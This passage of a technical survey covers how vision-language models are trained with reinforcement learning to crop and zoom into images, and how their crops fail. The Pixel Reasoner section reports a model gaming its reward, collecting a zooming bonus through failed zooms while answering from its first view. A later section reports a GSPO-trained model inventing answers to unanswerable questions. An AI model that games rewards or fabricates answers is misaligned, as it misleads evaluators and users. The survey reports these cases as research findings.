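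The gap affects how to read the InSight-o3 results. Li and colleagues say their systems, which crop, surpass o3 on a variety of benchmarks, but they were probably comparing them with an o3 that couldn't crop. GPT-5-mini with the searcher scores ten points above the 76.4% and nine points below OpenAI's figure.

### Cropping in current commercial models

OpenAI's current models still crop through code. According to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* documentation, GPT-6 Astra can use Code Interpreter to crop, zoom, rotate or read individual pixels. *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding*, a guide to an earlier model, recommends adding the tool when a person would inspect several parts of the image before answering. It recommends sending dense scans and images with tiny labels at their original size instead.

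The tool can be expensive. In *Huge escalation in input tokens when using code_interpreter*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asks why adding the tool made the token count jump. According to the reply, each image the model makes is fed back as input for more reasoning, particularly at higher effort. Capping output tokens lowers the bill but makes some requests fail.

Google gave Gemini 3 Flash a similar ability, called Agentic Vision. The model plans, writes Python that crops, rotates or annotates the image, and looks at the result before it answers. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind gives Gemini 3 Flash the ability to actively explore images* reports that Google claims a 5 to 10 percent improvement across vision benchmarks. It adds that some features did not yet work automatically, so users may have to ask for them.

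Vohra and Xu's two-step zoom, which allows one crop per question, gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic's Claude gains from cropping. Haiku 5.5 gained about 14 points and Sonnet 5.5 about 9. A developer who wants Claude to crop repeatedly can give it a tool like the one above.

### How a model learns to crop

Commercial companies publish little about how they train this ability, so most of what follows comes from open models. Their developers train them with two methods, often one after the other.

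Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on complete example trajectories, each containing reasoning, boxes, returned crops and an answer. This makes the model more likely to write the same reasoning, boxes and answer. Developers leave the returned crops out of the training loss because the tool produces them.

The other method is reinforcement learning. The open cropping models mostly use a version called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization).

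1. The model attempts the same question several times, for example 16.
2. A program or another model scores each attempt, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Training subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. Training makes everything the model wrote in an attempt with a positive advantage more likely, and everything in an attempt with a negative one less likely. A limit keeps any single update small.

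If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Every part of an attempt gets the same advantage, so a badly placed box in a right attempt gets +1.73, as do a thoughtful sentence and the final answer.

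### DeepEyes: a bonus for crops that end well

In *DeepEyes*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO and no worked examples. At first the model rarely zoomed in, and when it did, it often chose poor regions and received little reward. The team used two measures to address these problems.

The model got an extra reward whenever it answered correctly and had zoomed at least once. To choose the training questions, the researchers had the untrained model attempt each one eight times and dropped those it always or never got right, because they would have taught it little. For questions about fine detail, they favoured ones the model got wrong from the whole image but right when given the correct crop.

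During training, the model first zoomed clumsily, then very often, and then more selectively. Its V* score rose from 71.2% to 90.1%, ahead of the untrained 32B model in the same family at 87.9%. Its HR-Bench scores rose less, by 6.3 points at 4K and 7.3 at 8K.

### Pixel Reasoner: a bonus for trying

*Pixel Reasoner* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "learning trap" for the pattern described earlier, in which training discourages zooming before the model has learned to do it well. The paper adds that many training questions don't need a zoom, which makes the tool easy to abandon.

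Su and colleagues began with 7,500 worked examples. GPT-4o wrote the text, but they did not let it produce whole trajectories because it sometimes made a bad crop, ignored it and still answered correctly. A model that copied such examples would learn to disregard its crops. Instead, they used a fixed template of describing the picture, zooming in on the known location of the evidence, describing what is there, and answering. In some examples they inserted a wrong crop before the right one so that the model would learn to recover.

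The reinforcement learning then added a curiosity bonus. For each question, training measures the share of attempts that zoom. If that share is below a target, every attempt that zooms earns a bonus in proportion to the shortfall. For example, if the target is 30% and the model zooms in 2 of 16 attempts (12.5%), each of those two attempts earns a bonus proportional to the shortfall of 17.5 percentage points. Once 5 of the 16 attempts zoom, the bonus is zero. A separate penalty discourages very long series of zooms.

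The full method raised the V* score from 70.4% to 84.3%. Without the curiosity bonus, the share of attempts that zoomed fell from about 55% to zero within 240 training steps, but that version still scored 81.1%. A version without the worked examples also stopped zooming and scored 81.7%. Models that stopped zooming during training therefore gained about 11 of the full method's 14 points.

When Su and colleagues left out the worked examples that contained mistakes, the model zoomed more and more often, and a growing share of its requests failed. Some of its attempts reached the right answer despite containing error messages from the tool. The model was collecting the bonus for zooming while working out the answer from its first look at the image.

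### Mini-o3: many turns

DeepEyes made only about one crop per question on the 4K version of HR-Bench. In *Mini-o3*, Lai, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that keeps looking when its first crops are wrong. They collected 4,000 training questions like those in the VisualProbe test. They wrote six demonstrations by hand, had another vision model imitate them on new questions, and kept about 6,000 trajectories that ended in a correct answer.

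Reinforcement learning can discourage long searches. Training needs a limit on turns, six in this case, and at the start more than 20% of attempts hit a limit before giving an answer. Ordinary GRPO scores those attempts as wrong, so the model learns to answer early. Lai and colleagues left unfinished attempts out of the update, which they call over-turn masking. The trained model could then search for far longer than it had in training, and its accuracy on the hard VisualProbe questions kept rising as they raised the limit from 4 turns to 32.

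The table gives the results, in percent, of removing one part of the recipe at a time, with images limited to one million pixels.

| Version | VisualProbe, hard | Medium | Easy | Average turns in correct attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 44.4 | 47.9 | 67.4 | 5.5 |
| Without the hard training questions | 35.8 | 46.4 | 66.7 | 4.8 |
| Without over-turn masking | 32.2 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 3.0 |
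| Without worked examples | 25.4 | 18.7 | 57.3 | 1.0 |

The version without worked examples stopped searching entirely, although DeepEyes did well on V* without them. The results are compatible because one good crop is usually enough on V*, while the hard VisualProbe questions often need several.

Lai and colleagues also tested the earlier models themselves, averaging the results of 32 runs per question on V* and VisualProbe. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

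| Model | V*, as first reported | V*, 32 runs | VisualProbe, hard, 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the starting point for all three | 70.4 and 71.2 | 75.5 | 23.9 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84.3 | 86.3 | 28.8 |
| DeepEyes | 90.1 | 83.3 | 35.1 |
| Mini-o3 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 48.0 |

DeepEyes's gain over its base model shrinks from 19 points to 8 when the same group tests both models. Small differences between these systems' V* scores are weak evidence that one is better than another. Mini-o3 has a large lead on VisualProbe, but its training questions came from the same collection as the test questions.

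### Thyme: learning to write the code

Thyme needed far more worked examples than the others, about 500,000, because it had to learn several operations and when not to use them. In 100,000 of these examples, the question is answered without code. Others crop, rotate, raise contrast, calculate or correct a failed first attempt. Zhang and colleagues ran all the code and discarded examples that crashed. A larger vision model then checked that each operation had achieved its purpose, and people reviewed the remaining examples. For rotation, the researchers had to supply the correct angle because current models mostly couldn't work out how far a picture had been turned.

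Reinforcement learning needs varied attempts, so the model picks its words partly at random during training. This randomness is hardly a problem for models that draw boxes, but in code one wrong character can break the program. Zhang and colleagues therefore sampled the reasoning at a temperature of 1 and the code at a temperature of 0, which removes the randomness.

The extra operations don't guarantee that the crops improve the answers. Thyme scored almost as well when it had to answer without its tool. Zhang and colleagues list inaccurate crops and useless code among its failures.

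### What the training teaches

After training, all these models score higher with their tool than the untrained model did. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the improvement comes from the tool. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no earlier practice with cropping, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had some. The reward depended only on the final answer. At 21 points during training, they tested each model on V*, HR-Bench and VisualProbe, with and without the zoom tool.

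The two tests split the improvement into two parts:

change in accuracy with the tool = change in accuracy without the tool + change in the gap between the two

Ma and colleagues added up the size of each part over all of training. The gap between accuracy with and without the tool accounted for 30% of the total movement in Qwen2.5-VL and 22% in Qwen3-VL. Most of the improvement appeared even when the model answered from a single look. In Qwen3-VL, accuracy without the tool rose faster than accuracy with it, so the tool became less important.

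Training with the crop tool made little difference to how well the models answered without it. Ma and colleagues trained both models on the same questions with and without the tool, then tested them without it. Qwen2.5-VL scored 63.6% after training with the tool and 64.4% after training without it. Qwen3-VL scored 68.1% and 67.8%, respectively.

The gap has four components. A crop can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one, and having the tool available can make answers better or worse even when the model doesn't use it. Before training, describing the tool in the instructions while forbidding its use lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 48.4% to 42.6% and Qwen3-VL's from 53.0% to 40.0%. Training mostly reduced the harm from crops and from the tool's availability. The share of answers that crops corrected rose early and then levelled off in Qwen2.5-VL, and fell steadily in Qwen3-VL. Ma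 and colleagues conclude that the models learn to "safely coexist" with the tool rather than master it.

They also examined 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong without the tool, both before and after training, and still got wrong with it. In 271, the model never asked for a crop. They labelled 100 of these by hand and judged that it should have cropped in 82. The model did crop in the other 99 of the 370 questions. The crop was in the wrong place in 52, the crop was right but the answer was still wrong in 37, and the target was hard to make out even after zooming in 10. If the sample of 100 is typical, about 60% of the 370 failures come from not cropping when a crop was needed.

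Some results suggest that the crops matter more. *Adaptive Visual KV Cache Reuse for Efficient Multi-Turn Iterative Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports that Mini-o3's accuracy drops substantially when the crops it requests are removed. This test is harsher than taking away the tool, because a model without the tool can answer immediately, while Mini-o3 continues a search that returns nothing. But Mini-o3 also gains from extra turns, and Ma and colleagues trained their models without the worked examples that Lai and colleagues found essential for long searches. Ma and colleagues' result probably applies better to training that rewards only the answer than to every training method. However, Qwen3-VL had already been trained to crop and showed the same pattern, which suggests that the pattern isn't limited to models new to cropping.

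### Why rewarding the answer may not improve the crops

These habits plausibly arise because a reward for the final answer gives little information about whether the crop helped, and none in a single attempt. If the model zooms in on an empty patch of sky and then answers correctly from its first view of the full image, GRPO makes the useless zoom more likely along with the rest of the attempt.

Over many attempts, training should still come to favor useful crops, because they lead to right answers more often, but how quickly depends on the question. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts, 8 with a useful crop and 8 with a useless one. On an easy question, it might be right 85% of the time with the useful crop and 80% with the useless one. Chance alone typically shifts the difference by about 19 points in a group this small, so the 5-point advantage is very hard to detect. On a question that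 the model needs a closer look to answer, the rates might be 90% and 10%, and the advantage is obvious in a single group.

A bonus for using the tool can make matters worse. DeepEyes gives its bonus regardless of what the zoom showed, so a pointless zoom before an easy answer earns more reward than answering directly.

This explanation is still a hypothesis. It fits the version of Pixel Reasoner that collected its bonus despite failed zooms well, but it fits Ma and colleagues' data less neatly. They examined 269 cases in which a crop had corrected an answer. Human judges and Gemini 3 Pro both found the crop sensible in 93% of the cases for Qwen3-VL and 63% for Qwen2.5-VL, although the reward had depended only on answers. However, a sensible crop is most likely in successful cases like these. Bad habits may also have other causes, such as worked examples that contain useless crops, or a base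 model that never learned to zoom. A later section covers tests that replace DeepEyes's crops with noise, and an audit of whether crops cause the answers that follow them.

### Training on questions that need the crop

If the hypothesis is right, one remedy is to train on questions where a useless crop leads to a wrong answer. DeepEyes's filter and Mini-o3's hard questions both serve this purpose. Final scores rose, but the results don't show how much better the individual crops became.

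Another way to make the crop necessary is to withhold detail from the first pass. *Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping* found, as noted earlier, that models largely ignored their crops when the full image was already sharp. Mini-o3 gives a more detailed picture of the effect:

| Largest image allowed | VisualProbe, hard (% correct) | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 megapixels | 36.4 | 8.0 |
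| 1 megapixel | 44.4 | 6.3 |
| 2 megapixels | 48.0 | 6.5 |
| 12 megapixels | 36.1 | 1.0 |

The model did much worse with 12-megapixel images than with 2-megapixel ones, despite having six times as many pixels, because it stopped after one turn. It may have stopped partly because Mini-o3's context holds 32,000 tokens and a 12-megapixel image takes about 15,000 of them, which leaves little room for further looks. At 0.5 megapixels, the model searched longest but misread more.

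Withholding detail seems to matter less when a separate model does the searching. Li and colleagues trained their searcher with a planner that received either small or large images, then tested both versions with large ones. Both averaged 64.7% over six benchmarks.

### Rewarding the crop itself

A developer can also score the crop directly. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) splits the training into two stages. The first rewards the model only for using its tools well, which include zooming, rotating, flipping and drawing points or lines. The second rewards correct answers and lets the model use the tools as it likes. The aim is for the model to master the tools before it needs them, so that it does not give up on zooming as Pixel Reasoner's weaker versions did. InSight-o3's searcher got most of its gain from training on box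 overlap, which suggests that such rewards can work, though that system has a separate planner.

This approach needs images on which someone has marked the right region. It also can't fix every failure. Ma and colleagues examined 99 failures that involved a crop, and in 37 of them the crop was already right.

Peng and colleagues' method, described earlier, scores each request by whether the crop makes the correct answer more likely, so it needs no marked boxes. It outperforms training on answers alone, which is the best evidence so far that the reward is part of the problem. Other groups reward crops that match the regions people would use.

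*Deep But Reliable* (2025) penalizes redundancy during training to discourage models from repeatedly looking at the same things. In its example, the model trained with the penalty reconsiders its choices and explores the image at several scales, while some of the alternatives end in wrong answers.

None of these rewards deals fully with the most common failure in Ma and colleagues' sample, where the model never asks for a crop. A reward that scores each crop can't apply when there is no crop. Ma and colleagues also tried a simple bonus for using the tool, but it mainly changed how often the models zoomed and brought no lasting improvement on the hard questions. They suggest rewarding crops that fix answers the model would otherwise get wrong and penalising crops that spoil answers it already had right, but they have not yet trained a model that way. ZoomLynx, described in the next section,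 instead learns from its own failed crops.

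## When the crop misses or cuts off the evidence

To fix a wrong answer, such as the "1" in the railway-station example, a developer has to know which step failed. The planner may have chosen the wrong region or cropped the right one badly, or the reader may have misread a good crop.

### How crops fail

*ZoomLynx* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways its own zooming model fails and gives a test that exposes each one. Li and colleagues grade a crop as high quality if it tightly encloses the target and the context the question needs, medium if it takes in much more than that, and low if it misses or cuts off either. The table combines the two schemes and adds failures that other groups found.

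| Failure | What the trajectory shows | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Target missed | The crop shows background or a lookalike | Another area |
| Target truncated | Part of the target runs off the crop's edge | A shifted or wider box |
| Context or second region left out | The target is whole, but the answer also depends on something outside the crop | Separate crops, or the whole image alongside |
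| Crop too wide | The target is inside but still small and blurred | A second crop inside the first |
| Same area again | The new box nearly coincides with an earlier one | An area not yet searched |
| Right crop misread | The target is whole and legible, and the answer is wrong | More enlargement or a better reader |
| Right crop spoils a right answer | The model would have answered correctly without it | Direct answering |

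The last failure isn't visible in a single trajectory, because only a second run without the crop can show that the model didn't need it to answer.

A crop that misses the evidence can also seem to answer the question. In one of Gong and colleagues' examples, the question is whether the woman wearing a black mask is using a crutch. An early crop showed a woman in a black mask leaning on a railing, with no crutch visible, and a planner could easily have answered "no". PixelEyes instead searched the other side of the shopping mall and found another woman in a black mask, sitting on a bench and holding a crutch.

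Wei and colleagues measured how often crops are badly framed. They built Aperture-580, a benchmark of 580 questions with the evidence marked, and tested Qwen3-VL-4B on it before any training of their own. On 193 questions that needed a closer look, the centre of the model's first crop fell inside the marked region 59% of the time. About 13% of the crops were smaller than the region, so they cut part of it off, and 56% were more than twice the region's size.

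Widening a crop can reduce accuracy even when the whole target stays in view. Ge and colleagues took failures that a correct crop had repaired and doubled the padding around the region. The wider crop repaired only 68% to 71% of them, probably because the target then received fewer of the crop's tokens.

Questions with evidence in several places are harder still. The untrained Qwen3-VL-4B correctly answered 63% of the Aperture-580 questions that needed one region, but only 41% of those that needed more than one.

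A program can easily detect repeated crops by comparing each new box with the earlier ones. Wei and colleagues count a crop as a repeat if its intersection over union with an earlier crop is at least 0.8. They also had GPT-5.5 judge whether partly overlapping crops added anything. The untrained model's last crop added nothing in 13 of the 141 attempts with at least two crops on Aperture-580, and in 27% of such attempts on ZoomBench. Gong and colleagues saw worse repetition in a model they had trained on Mini-o3's trajectories. The model kept cropping the same or nested areas until it ran out of turns.

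### Finding the target and reading it

Benchmarks that check only the final answer can't show whether the planner chose the wrong region or the reader misread a good crop. Gong and colleagues built Pinpoint-Bench to distinguish these errors. It has 433 questions on photographs that average 5500 by 3516 pixels, and annotators outlined every target. The questions give no hint of the target's location, with wording such as "the umbrella" rather than "the umbrella at the bottom left".

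The benchmark reports accuracy and a localisation success rate, which is the share of questions on which at least one crop overlapped the target. Together, the two measures divide the questions as follows, in percent.

| Model | Touched the target, right answer | Touched the target, wrong answer | Never touched the target | Right answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Reasoner | 16.4 | 30.5 | 53.1 | 29.8 |
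| DeepEyes | 10.2 | 10.6 | 79.2 | 39.7 |
| Mini-o3 | 40.2 | 38.3 | 21.5 | 44.3 |
| PixelEyes, 4B | 50.3 | 26.6 | 23.1 | 54.7 |

Mini-o3's crops touched the target on 78.5% of questions, but it answered only 44.3% correctly. On 38.3% of questions, it answered wrong even though a crop had touched the target. That is more than the 34-point gap between the first two figures because 18 of its right answers came without a crop that touched the target.

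DeepEyes answered 172 questions correctly, but on 128 of them no crop had touched the target. It must have answered those from its first view of the image or by guessing, so its accuracy is a poor measure of how well it searches.

Gong and colleagues call the gap between how often a crop touches the target and how often the model answers correctly "inattentional blindness", after the human failure to notice something in plain view. The term is too strong, because their test counts a success if any crop contains even one pixel of the target. A crop that cuts the target in half passes, as does one that covers nearly the whole photograph. The 38.3% therefore includes targets that were cut off or too small to read, along with genuine misreadings.

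ZoomLynx uses stricter tests, which measure coverage as the fraction of the marked region that lies inside the crop. Suppose the first crop in the station example contained 55 of the sign's 100 pixels of width. Coverage would be 0.55, so the crop would pass Pinpoint-Bench's test and ZoomLynx's looser threshold of one half. It would fail ZoomLynx's stricter threshold, containment, which requires coverage of 1. The reader would see a "1" and could easily give the wrong answer.

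ZoomLynx also counts a crop that contains the marked region as tight if its area is at most twice the region's. This measure suits large targets better than small ones. A 512-pixel crop around the 100-pixel sign has 26 times the sign's area, so it doesn't count as tight, even though 512 pixels is a sensible minimum crop size.

Loose cropping seems to explain part of Mini-o3's gap between finding the target and answering correctly. Gong and colleagues note that its boxes tend to be large and coarse. PixelEyes, which crops tightly around an outline, overlapped the target about as often but then answered incorrectly on 26.6% of questions, 12 points fewer than Mini-o3. Some of that difference may come from PixelEyes's newer base model, which may be better at reading the crops.

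Even a strong model with precise crops can misread the evidence. Gemini-3-Flash with PixelEyes' tools cropped at least part of the target on 90.0% of questions and answered 68.4% correctly, up from 42.3% without the tools. It therefore answered at least a fifth of the questions wrongly despite having part of the target in a crop. In one case, the 4B version immediately found a clock on a tower, reported the hour hand between 4 and 5 and the minute hand at 12, and wrongly concluded that the hour hand pointed to 4. A better crop would not have helped, because the two readings were inconsistent. When the minute hand is at 12, the hour hand points directly at a number.

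### Right crops that spoil right answers

A correct crop can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Ge and colleagues measured how often a model answered correctly on the first pass, with more than half of the probability on the right answer, but no longer did so after receiving the oracle crop. This happened on 2% to 4% of questions in V* and TextVQA and 3% to 6% in ZoomBench.

Whether such losses matter depends on how much useful detail the crop adds. On V* with heavily shrunk images, the correct crop fixed 75 of Qwen2.5-VL's wrong answers and made 6 of its right answers wrong. On ZoomBench, also heavily shrunk, it fixed 135 of Qwen3-VL's answers and spoiled 53. On TextVQA at full size, it spoiled more answers than it fixed, 39 against 19 for Qwen3-VL and 30 against 21 for Qwen2.5-VL.

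That last comparison is lopsided because it counts every loss but counts a repair only if a random crop did not also fix the answer. In plain accuracy, Qwen2.5-VL gained about two points from the crop, and Qwen3-VL gained nothing.

Ge and colleagues did not investigate why the answers changed. The road sign example in LookWise, where cropping changed the model's answer from "speeding" to "slow down", suggests one reason. The crop was accurate and legible, but the question was about what the street prohibits, and slowing down is what the sign recommends. The model apparently gave more weight to a large, sharp phrase that resembled an answer than to the question.

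LookWise guards against crops that miss the evidence by having the model answer from the whole image before deciding whether to crop. It then averages the probabilities the model gave to the words of that answer. If the average is above a threshold, LookWise keeps the answer. Otherwise, it crops the image and asks the model again.

In support, Shen and colleagues compared the model's confidence before and after cropping on two sets of questions. Where cropping did not raise confidence, it had usually been high to begin with. This is partly automatic, since a confidence of 0.98 has almost no room to rise. The comparison also measured confidence, not correctness, so it doesn't show that the threshold catches the answers a crop would make wrong. The check can't help when the model is confidently wrong, which Vohra and Xu found to be common in Gemini models.

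### Targets that the first pass cannot show

The hardest failures begin before the first crop, when the system shrinks the photograph. On Pinpoint-Bench, the average target fills 0.07% of the photograph, or about 116 by 116 pixels. PixelEyes shrinks each photograph to at most two megapixels, which leaves the average target about 37 pixels across, little more than the width of one token. Many targets are smaller than that, and some become too small for a planner to recognise.

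Refining the planner's box can't recover evidence far outside it. For a 400-pixel box, FOVEA's widest candidate reaches only 100 pixels further on each side. If the target lies beyond that, the model may correctly output that no candidate is sufficient, but the program still has to return one.

When a planner can't see its target, it can examine the whole image in more detail, by raising the pixel budget or cutting the image into tiles, or it can reason about where an unseen target would matter. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach for self-driving cars. A car can save computation by running its object detector on a shrunken camera frame, but it may then miss a vehicle cutting in ahead. Similarly, human drivers check their blind spot before changing lanes because a car there would change what they do, however unlikely it is, and they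 ignore the blind spot when driving straight.

Their method, DGSP, applies this test to the controller, the software that chooses the car's action.

1. The detector processes the shrunken frame, and the controller chooses a provisional action, such as slowing down.
2. The program places an imaginary object at one point after another on the road ahead and checks whether the controller's action would change. The points where it would change form the decision-sensitivity field.
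3. The program also lists the detections that the current action depends on, because one of them may be false or in the wrong position.
4. A stronger detector examines sharp crops of these areas only, and its results replace the coarse ones.
5. The new results can change the action, and with it the areas that matter. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until no unchecked area remains.

For a simple braking controller, the rules determine which area needs checking. Each object requires a certain deceleration, and the largest requirement sets the action. Suppose the car brakes gently when the required deceleration reaches 2 metres per second squared and hard when it reaches 5, and a truck ahead requires 3. An unseen object can change the action only if it requires at least 5, so the search covers only a short stretch of road. If the truck already requires hard braking, no unseen object can make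 the car do more, and only the truck needs checking.

One frame in the paper shows why the repetition is necessary. The coarse detector found a truck that required slowing down. The sharp crop showed the truck closing more slowly than the detector had estimated, so the controller went back to keeping its speed. At that speed, a new stretch of road mattered, so the program checked it, found nothing and kept going.

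Pham Cong and colleagues prove that, for two classes of controller, DGSP returns the same action as processing the whole frame at high resolution. The proof assumes that the detector finds the same objects in a crop as in the full frame, and that the crops cover every object in the sensitive area. Real images meet these conditions only approximately. On three driving datasets, the action matched on 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, while the detectors processed 22% to 27% as many pixels as high-resolution processing of the whole frame requires. When the researchers artificially enforced both conditions, the match rose to at least 99.7%.

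The guarantee is relative to what the stronger detector would find in the full frame, so an object it would miss there stays missed. The method also depends on a controller with a handful of possible actions, most of which a distant object can't affect. Pham Cong and colleagues tested it only on driving. Some image questions similarly depend on only part of the image. If the question is whether anyone is inside a fenced area, only that area can change the answer, and a planner should enlarge it even if the first pass shows nobody there. But if the question is "What color is the umbrella?" and the image is a photograph of a dense city, the planner can't rule out any region.

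### Checking a crop before using it

To recover from a bad crop, a model must first detect it. In InSight-o3, both the searcher and the planner can do this. In one case, the planner requested an area around square B4 of a map, and the searcher detected that its first crop showed a different area and moved the box. The planner's instructions also include a warning that the search tool is imprecise.

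In one chart question, the untrained searcher returned only part of the region the planner had asked for. On the next request, it reported that the region didn't exist, and the planner answered wrongly. A false report of absence may be worse than a bad crop, because the planner gets no image that could reveal the mistake.

These checks should catch misses more reliably than truncation. When a crop lands on a satellite dish instead of an umbrella, the mistake is obvious once the image is enlarged. But cutting "14" down to "1" leaves a plausible number, and the only warning in the station example was a sliver at the crop's edge. ZoomLynx's instructions therefore call for checking that every crop shows the right target, the whole target, enough of its surroundings, and enough detail to read.

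### ZoomLynx: training on repaired mistakes

ZoomLynx is a version of Qwen3-VL-4B with a single zoom tool and a limit of three crop requests per question. Invalid requests, such as those for a region that is too small, count toward this limit. After each crop, the model can request another, answer, or stop and give a reason, for example that the target is absent or the evidence is insufficient.

The tool returns the crop at its original resolution. If the crop's shorter side is under 224 pixels, the tool normally adds a copy enlarged by Real-ESRGAN, an AI upscaler. The model's instructions are to rely on the original where the two conflict.

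Wei and colleagues tested what the upscaler contributes, which the studies of region selection had not done. Replacing it with ordinary enlargement changed accuracy by less than one point, well within chance. On questions where the tool had enlarged a crop, removing the enlarged copy lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, though the uncertainty range reaches zero. Enlargement probably helps, but the detail the upscaler invents has no measurable effect on accuracy.

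The training examples come from the model's own errors.

1. An early version of the model, trained on a small handmade set, attempts new questions with the tool.
2. If its first crop fails, Qwen3.8-Max, a much larger model, takes over. It receives the question, the failed request and the crop that came back.
3. The larger model writes a better continuation. In one example, the first crop showed only cabinet doors, and the continuation returns to the original image and crops the two buckets that the question is about.
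4. Training leaves the failed crop in the context but teaches only the continuation, so the model learns what to do after a miss without learning to make one.

These examples show the mistakes this particular model tends to make and then how to recover from them, whereas Pixel Reasoner inserted wrong crops deliberately.

The final set has about 237,000 examples. Besides recovery, they teach the model to answer without cropping when the whole image is enough, crop once, combine several regions, and stop when no crop can provide the answer.

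This training raised accuracy from 47.1% to 61.0% on ZoomBench, from 80.1% to 93.7% on V* and from 77.1% to 82.0% on the 4K version of HR-Bench. The ZoomBench gain depends on the wording of the instructions. Across five other wordings, the untrained model scored from 27% to 56%, while the trained model scored from 61% to 63%. With the untrained model's best wording, the gain shrinks from 14 points to 7.5. The trained model's consistency is useful, but the 14-point gain partly measures how well the model follows instructions.

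After training, the model located the evidence more often but cropped it less tightly. On the 193 questions mentioned earlier, the centre of the first crop fell inside the evidence 86% of the time, up from 59%. Average intersection over union fell from 0.42 to 0.36 because the trained model included more of the surroundings. Wei and colleagues attribute the wider crops to training that rewards covering the evidence but not cropping it tightly.

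### Comparison with larger models

After further training, described below, the best version of ZoomLynx scored 62.6% on ZoomBench and 94.8% on V*. GPT-5.5 scored 60.6% and 87.4%, and Gemini-3.1-pro 61.0% and 89.0%. Both answered from a single look without tools, while ZoomLynx could make three crops. So on questions about small details, a small model with a zoom tool can match a large one without it. This doesn't show that the small model sees better, and a zoom tool would probably raise the large models' scores too, as it did for the commercial models that Vohra and Xu tested.

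Even without tools, the large models led on other benchmarks. GPT-5.5 scored 90.0% on the 4K version of HR-Bench, six points above ZoomLynx's best score, and 75.7% on MME-RealWorld-Lite, more than eight points above. Qwen3.8-Max, which wrote the repairs, scored 67.1% on ZoomBench with no crop.

### Recovering from a forced bad crop

To test recovery separately, Wei and colleagues took 150 questions from each of two benchmarks and chose a first crop that covered less than a fifth of the evidence. For each question, every model received the same bad crop and then continued on its own. The table compares the untrained model with ZoomLynx after its main training, as percentages of each benchmark's 150 questions.

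| Outcome | Aperture-580, untrained | Aperture-580, ZoomLynx | ZoomBench, untrained | ZoomBench, ZoomLynx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer in an ordinary run | 57.3 | 58.0 | 48.7 | 62.7 |
| Right answer after the bad crop | 48.0 | 60.7 | 49.3 | 63.3 |
| Requested another crop | 95.3 | 99.3 | 82.7 | 96.7 |
| Later crop covered at least half the evidence | 70.0 | 89.3 | 52.7 | 56.7 |
| Later crop did so and the answer was right | 40.7 | 56.0 | 28.7 | 36.0 |

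On Aperture-580, the bad crop lowered the untrained model's accuracy by nine points but did not lower ZoomLynx's. The untrained model almost always tried again, but it tended to stay near the bad crop. In one case, the question was about a door number, but the forced crop showed the side of the entrance. The untrained model kept looking nearby and misread the number, while a trained version went back to the entrance wall, found the plaque and read 26.

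Finding the evidence again often wasn't enough to get the answer right. ZoomLynx covered at least half of the evidence on 89% of the Aperture-580 questions. It went on to answer correctly on 56% of all the questions, so on a third of them it covered that much of the evidence and still answered wrong. On one of those questions, the untrained model and all three trained versions found the umbrella but named the wrong colour.

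The ZoomBench result is less clear because the bad crop did not hurt even the untrained model. On about a fifth of the questions, that model answered correctly without making a crop that covered half the evidence. The marked regions in ZoomBench are large and include the surroundings, so a smaller crop can be enough, and most questions are multiple choice, so the model can guess correctly. Under a looser test, which requires a later crop to cover at least 0.3 more of the region than the bad crop did, recovery rose from 32.0% to 42.7%.

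A forced miss is probably easier to recover from than a natural one. When a model misses on its own, the target is often hard to see or looks like something else, which also makes the next attempt difficult. The 150 questions with forced misses include many where the model would otherwise have found the target the first time.

### Declining to answer

Sometimes no crop can settle the question because the target is absent or too blurred in the original image. Aperture-580 contains 74 such questions, which people checked by hand. The model should stop and explain why it can't answer, except in counting questions where the object is absent, since the correct answer is then zero.

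The untrained model declined to answer 52 of the 74 questions and invented an answer to 21. After the main training, it declined 59 and invented answers to 15. The gain of seven questions is modest, and the choice of scorer can move results on these questions by about 22 points.

A model can also decline to answer too readily. Wei and colleagues list this among the failures they looked for but don't report how often it happened. It can't have become widespread, because accuracy on the answerable questions also rose, from 67% to 77% when the whole image was enough and from 63% to 68% when one crop was needed.

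Some of the training examples are imperfect. Wei and colleagues print two in which the larger model stops because the budget has run out. In one it refuses to read an illegible label on a mixing console, and in the other it gives a boat's registration number anyway.

### What further training traded away

Wei and colleagues tried two kinds of further training, each starting from the same trained model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of responses to prefer the better one, such as a correct answer over its own wrong one, or zooming first over answering at once. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) is a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO. The model attempts each question eight times and is rewarded for correct answers and valid formatting, with a penalty for each crop. The table gives results on Aperture-580, in percent.

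| Measure | Untrained | Main training | With DPO | With GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped when the whole image was enough | 75.3 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 20.4 |
| Cropped when a crop was necessary | 83.2 | 87.1 | 88.4 | 83.1 |
| First crop contained all the evidence | 47.4 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 66.7 |
| Declined an unanswerable question | 70.3 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 59.5 |
| Overall accuracy | 60.9 | 71.6 | 66.7 | 64.8 |

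GSPO produced the model that made the fewest unnecessary crops. That model also skipped more of the necessary ones and invented answers to 30 of the 74 unanswerable questions, twice as many as before. Its scores on V*, ZoomBench and the 4K version of HR-Bench rose slightly, by 0.5, 0.2 and 1.9 points, so a developer who looked only at those benchmarks would have concluded that the training helped.

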